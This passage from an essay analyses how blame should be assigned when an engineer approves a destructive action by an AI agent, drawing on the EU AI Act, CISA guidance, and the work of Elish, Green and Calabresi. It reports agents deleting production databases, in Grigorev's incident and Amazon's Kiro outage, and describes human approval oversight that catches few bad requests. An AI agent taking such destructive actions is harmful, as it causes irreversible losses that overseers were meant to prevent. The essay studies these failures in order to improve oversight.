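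Under the draft guidelines, a company can't take a system out of the high-risk category by adding a person who approves its actions. The guidelines are not binding, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. In May 2026 the Commission noted proposals to widen the infrastructure category to systems integral to reliability and continuity. That could bring in many more agents, but the Commission thought it too early to amend the list.

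Other rules still apply to ordinary infrastructure agents. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) place agents that write and deploy code under the Act's transparency rules, and under the Cyber Resilience Act if the code goes into products with digital elements. They also list the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers harm from defective products, among the laws that agent providers face. Every company that uses AI must take measures to help its staff understand it, but since July the Act has made clear that companies don't have to guarantee any particular level of understanding. The Act therefore requires a company to give the engineer who approves an agent's actions little more than some help with learning about AI.

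### A tired or intoxicated overseer

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 mentions tiredness, sleep or alcohol. Competence, training and authority are lasting qualities, which an engineer still has at three in the morning, even if she has been drinking. A lawyer could argue, however, that someone who is barely awake can't "properly understand" a system, or that the "necessary support" includes a rested colleague.

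Article 26 leaves an employer's other legal duties in place, so limits on working hours still apply. Under one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, software that detects tired pilots or drivers does not count as emotion recognition, which the Act bans in most workplaces. An employer could therefore probably monitor an engineer's tiredness without breaking that ban, but neither article specifically requires it to find out whether she is tired. By contrast, American nuclear rules require plants to ask people called in unexpectedly about alcohol.

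Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a second person only for matches made by a remote biometric identification system. At least two competent people must separately confirm such a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The article doesn't require a second approver for deleting a database, even if the AI system deleting it is high-risk.

### Guidance on physical plant and on agents

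Operational technology means the computer systems that run physical plant, such as pumps, valves and generators. The main official guidance on using AI in these systems is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued it with American partners and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They warn that an AI system's model of a physical process can become less accurate over time, and that AI can lead to safety processes being bypassed. They expect owners and operators to manage these risks.

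According to SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*, the guidance ends by stressing human-in-the-loop decisions, failsafe mechanisms and anomaly detection. Failsafes matter for blame as well as for safety. A relief valve opens by itself when the pressure gets too high, even if the operator has just approved the wrong setting. If the owner never fitted one and the wrong setting causes an explosion, both the owner and the operator could have prevented it.

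Governments have been slower to give advice on agents. Nannini and colleagues reported in April 2026 that the EU's AI Office had published nothing specifically about them. In May, Singapore organised an international meeting of experts that led to the non-binding *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues. A companion report on agents sets out ten principles, including human oversight, giving agents only the access they need, and being able to interrupt them.

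Bengio and colleagues find that responsibility for managing the risks of agents is spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, and that none of them can make agents safe alone. This seems right as an account of causes, but it is less helpful after a loss, when each company can truthfully point to the others and only the engineer's name is in the approval log.

### Blaming the nearest person

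In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator can take the blame for a failure despite having had little control over the automated system. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the system's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel indicated only that the plant had sent the signal to close it. The operators made mistakes, and investigators criticised them, but the display had misled the operators about the valve.

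An engineer who approves an agent's requests could easily be wrongly blamed. She acts last, and the log records her name and the time. The people who chose the agent's permissions, or decided that a one-line description was enough, did so months earlier and may have left no comparable record. Elish's cases show that the wrong person can be blamed, but not how often this happens, and they don't imply that operators are never at fault.

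In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. Requiring oversight can then make matters worse, because it gives officials a reason to adopt a flawed system they might otherwise have rejected. Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and that the public be able to review both before the algorithm is adopted.

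The same thing could happen at a company. Suppose the shop's managers let an agent delete production databases because an engineer must approve each deletion. If she catches only 14% of the bad requests, her approval prevents few losses and mainly makes a dangerous permission look acceptable. Public review makes little sense for a shop, though it might for a city's water supply. The demand for evidence applies to both, and the shop could meet it by planting bad requests in a rehearsal before giving the agent permission.

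The EU Act avoids part of this criticism. Under Article 14, oversight is meant to address risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, so a provider can't offer an attentive human in place of a reliable system. But the article doesn't require anyone to measure how often overseers catch errors, which is the evidence Green wants.

### Why somebody should still be answerable

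If no particular person answers for a system, nobody has much reason to do the dull work that keeps it safe. A named person who expects to explain any loss has a reason to insist on a restore test and to refuse a migration that has no backup. She may also find it easier to refuse, because she can tell an impatient manager that she will have to account for the result. Elish's argument is compatible with naming someone, but it shows that the named person needs real control, which is a reason to choose her carefully.

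The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of accidents should generally fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. In the earlier invented example of a database deletion, an attentive reviewer saved $400 on average and an inattentive one $70. Requiring the agent to first save a restorable copy would save $495, however attentive the reviewer is. So whoever decides whether to impose that rule should answer for more of the loss than the person who approves the deletion.

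People who answer for a risk must have the means to manage it. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), providers that follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models must assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking the most serious risks. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, computing power and access to information. The code doesn't cover online shops, but a shop could follow the same principle by giving whoever answers for the database the power to change the agent's permissions and a budget for backups.

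An engineer who is blamed for an action she approved, but who can't redesign the agent's permissions, can protect herself only by refusing nearly everything or by keeping quiet about her mistakes.

### What makes blame fair

Before anyone blames a person for approving a bad action, they should check that she had four things:

- **Time.** The agent waited for her, and she could take as long as the decision needed.
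- **Information.** She could see what the action would do, or knew enough to recognise that something important was missing.
- **Power to refuse.** Her refusal would have stopped the action, and she wouldn't have suffered for it.
- **Fitness.** She was awake, sober and rested enough to use the other three.

These conditions overlap with those that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight, and they too are matters of degree. A person may also lack one through her own choice. An engineer who gets drunk after agreeing to be on call can't use her drunkenness to excuse a bad approval, though the fair criticism is that she drank or didn't hand over her shift. If an employer wakes an engineer four times in two nights and offers no replacement, the employer deserves most of the blame for her tiredness.

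The two best-known admissions or attributions of fault look rather different by this standard:

| | Grigorev's course platform | Amazon's Kiro outage |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Little, because the agent didn't have to wait | Not public |
| Information | He didn't know the state file had changed | Not public |
| Power to refuse | Yes, and he controlled the agent's permissions | Somebody controlled the permissions; whether anyone could refuse the action is unclear |
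| Fitness | Late evening, but no sign that he was impaired | Not public |

Alexey Grigorev lacked time and information at the moment of the deletion, so it would be harsh to blame him for failing to object. But he had turned off the permission checks, combined the two projects against the agent's advice and never fully tested his backups. He had time to think when he made those decisions. Grigorev includes among his own faults that the database was "too easy to delete", which is a fault in the setup more than in his attention that night. His acceptance of blame therefore seems fair. He is a poor example of a moral crumple zone because he both operated the system and designed its safeguards.

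If he had been an employee whose manager had combined the projects and switched off the checks to save time, he would deserve much less criticism for not objecting to the same sentence on the screen, and the manager would bear the most responsibility.

Amazon blamed the Kiro outage on "user error", meaning a role with the wrong permissions. That is a real human mistake, but the phrase doesn't identify the user. The engineer who ran Kiro may have set up the role, or may have inherited it without knowing how much it allowed. In the second case, blaming that engineer would fit Elish's description well, particularly because Amazon sells Kiro and the explanation protects Kiro's reputation. The public evidence doesn't settle which it was. Amazon responded by making peer review mandatory for access to production, which suggests that it saw a weakness in its procedures as well as a mistake by one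 person.

Investigators also judge an approval knowing how it turned out, which makes the danger look more obvious than it was. Safety specialists sometimes use a "substitution test", asking whether another competent person in the same position would have done the same. The shop could show the request the engineer approved to several colleagues, mixed in with harmless ones and without saying which led to the loss. If most of them approve it too, the problem was more with the request than with her. If nearly all of them refuse it when rested, she may have been careless, but investigators would still have to ask how long she had been awake.
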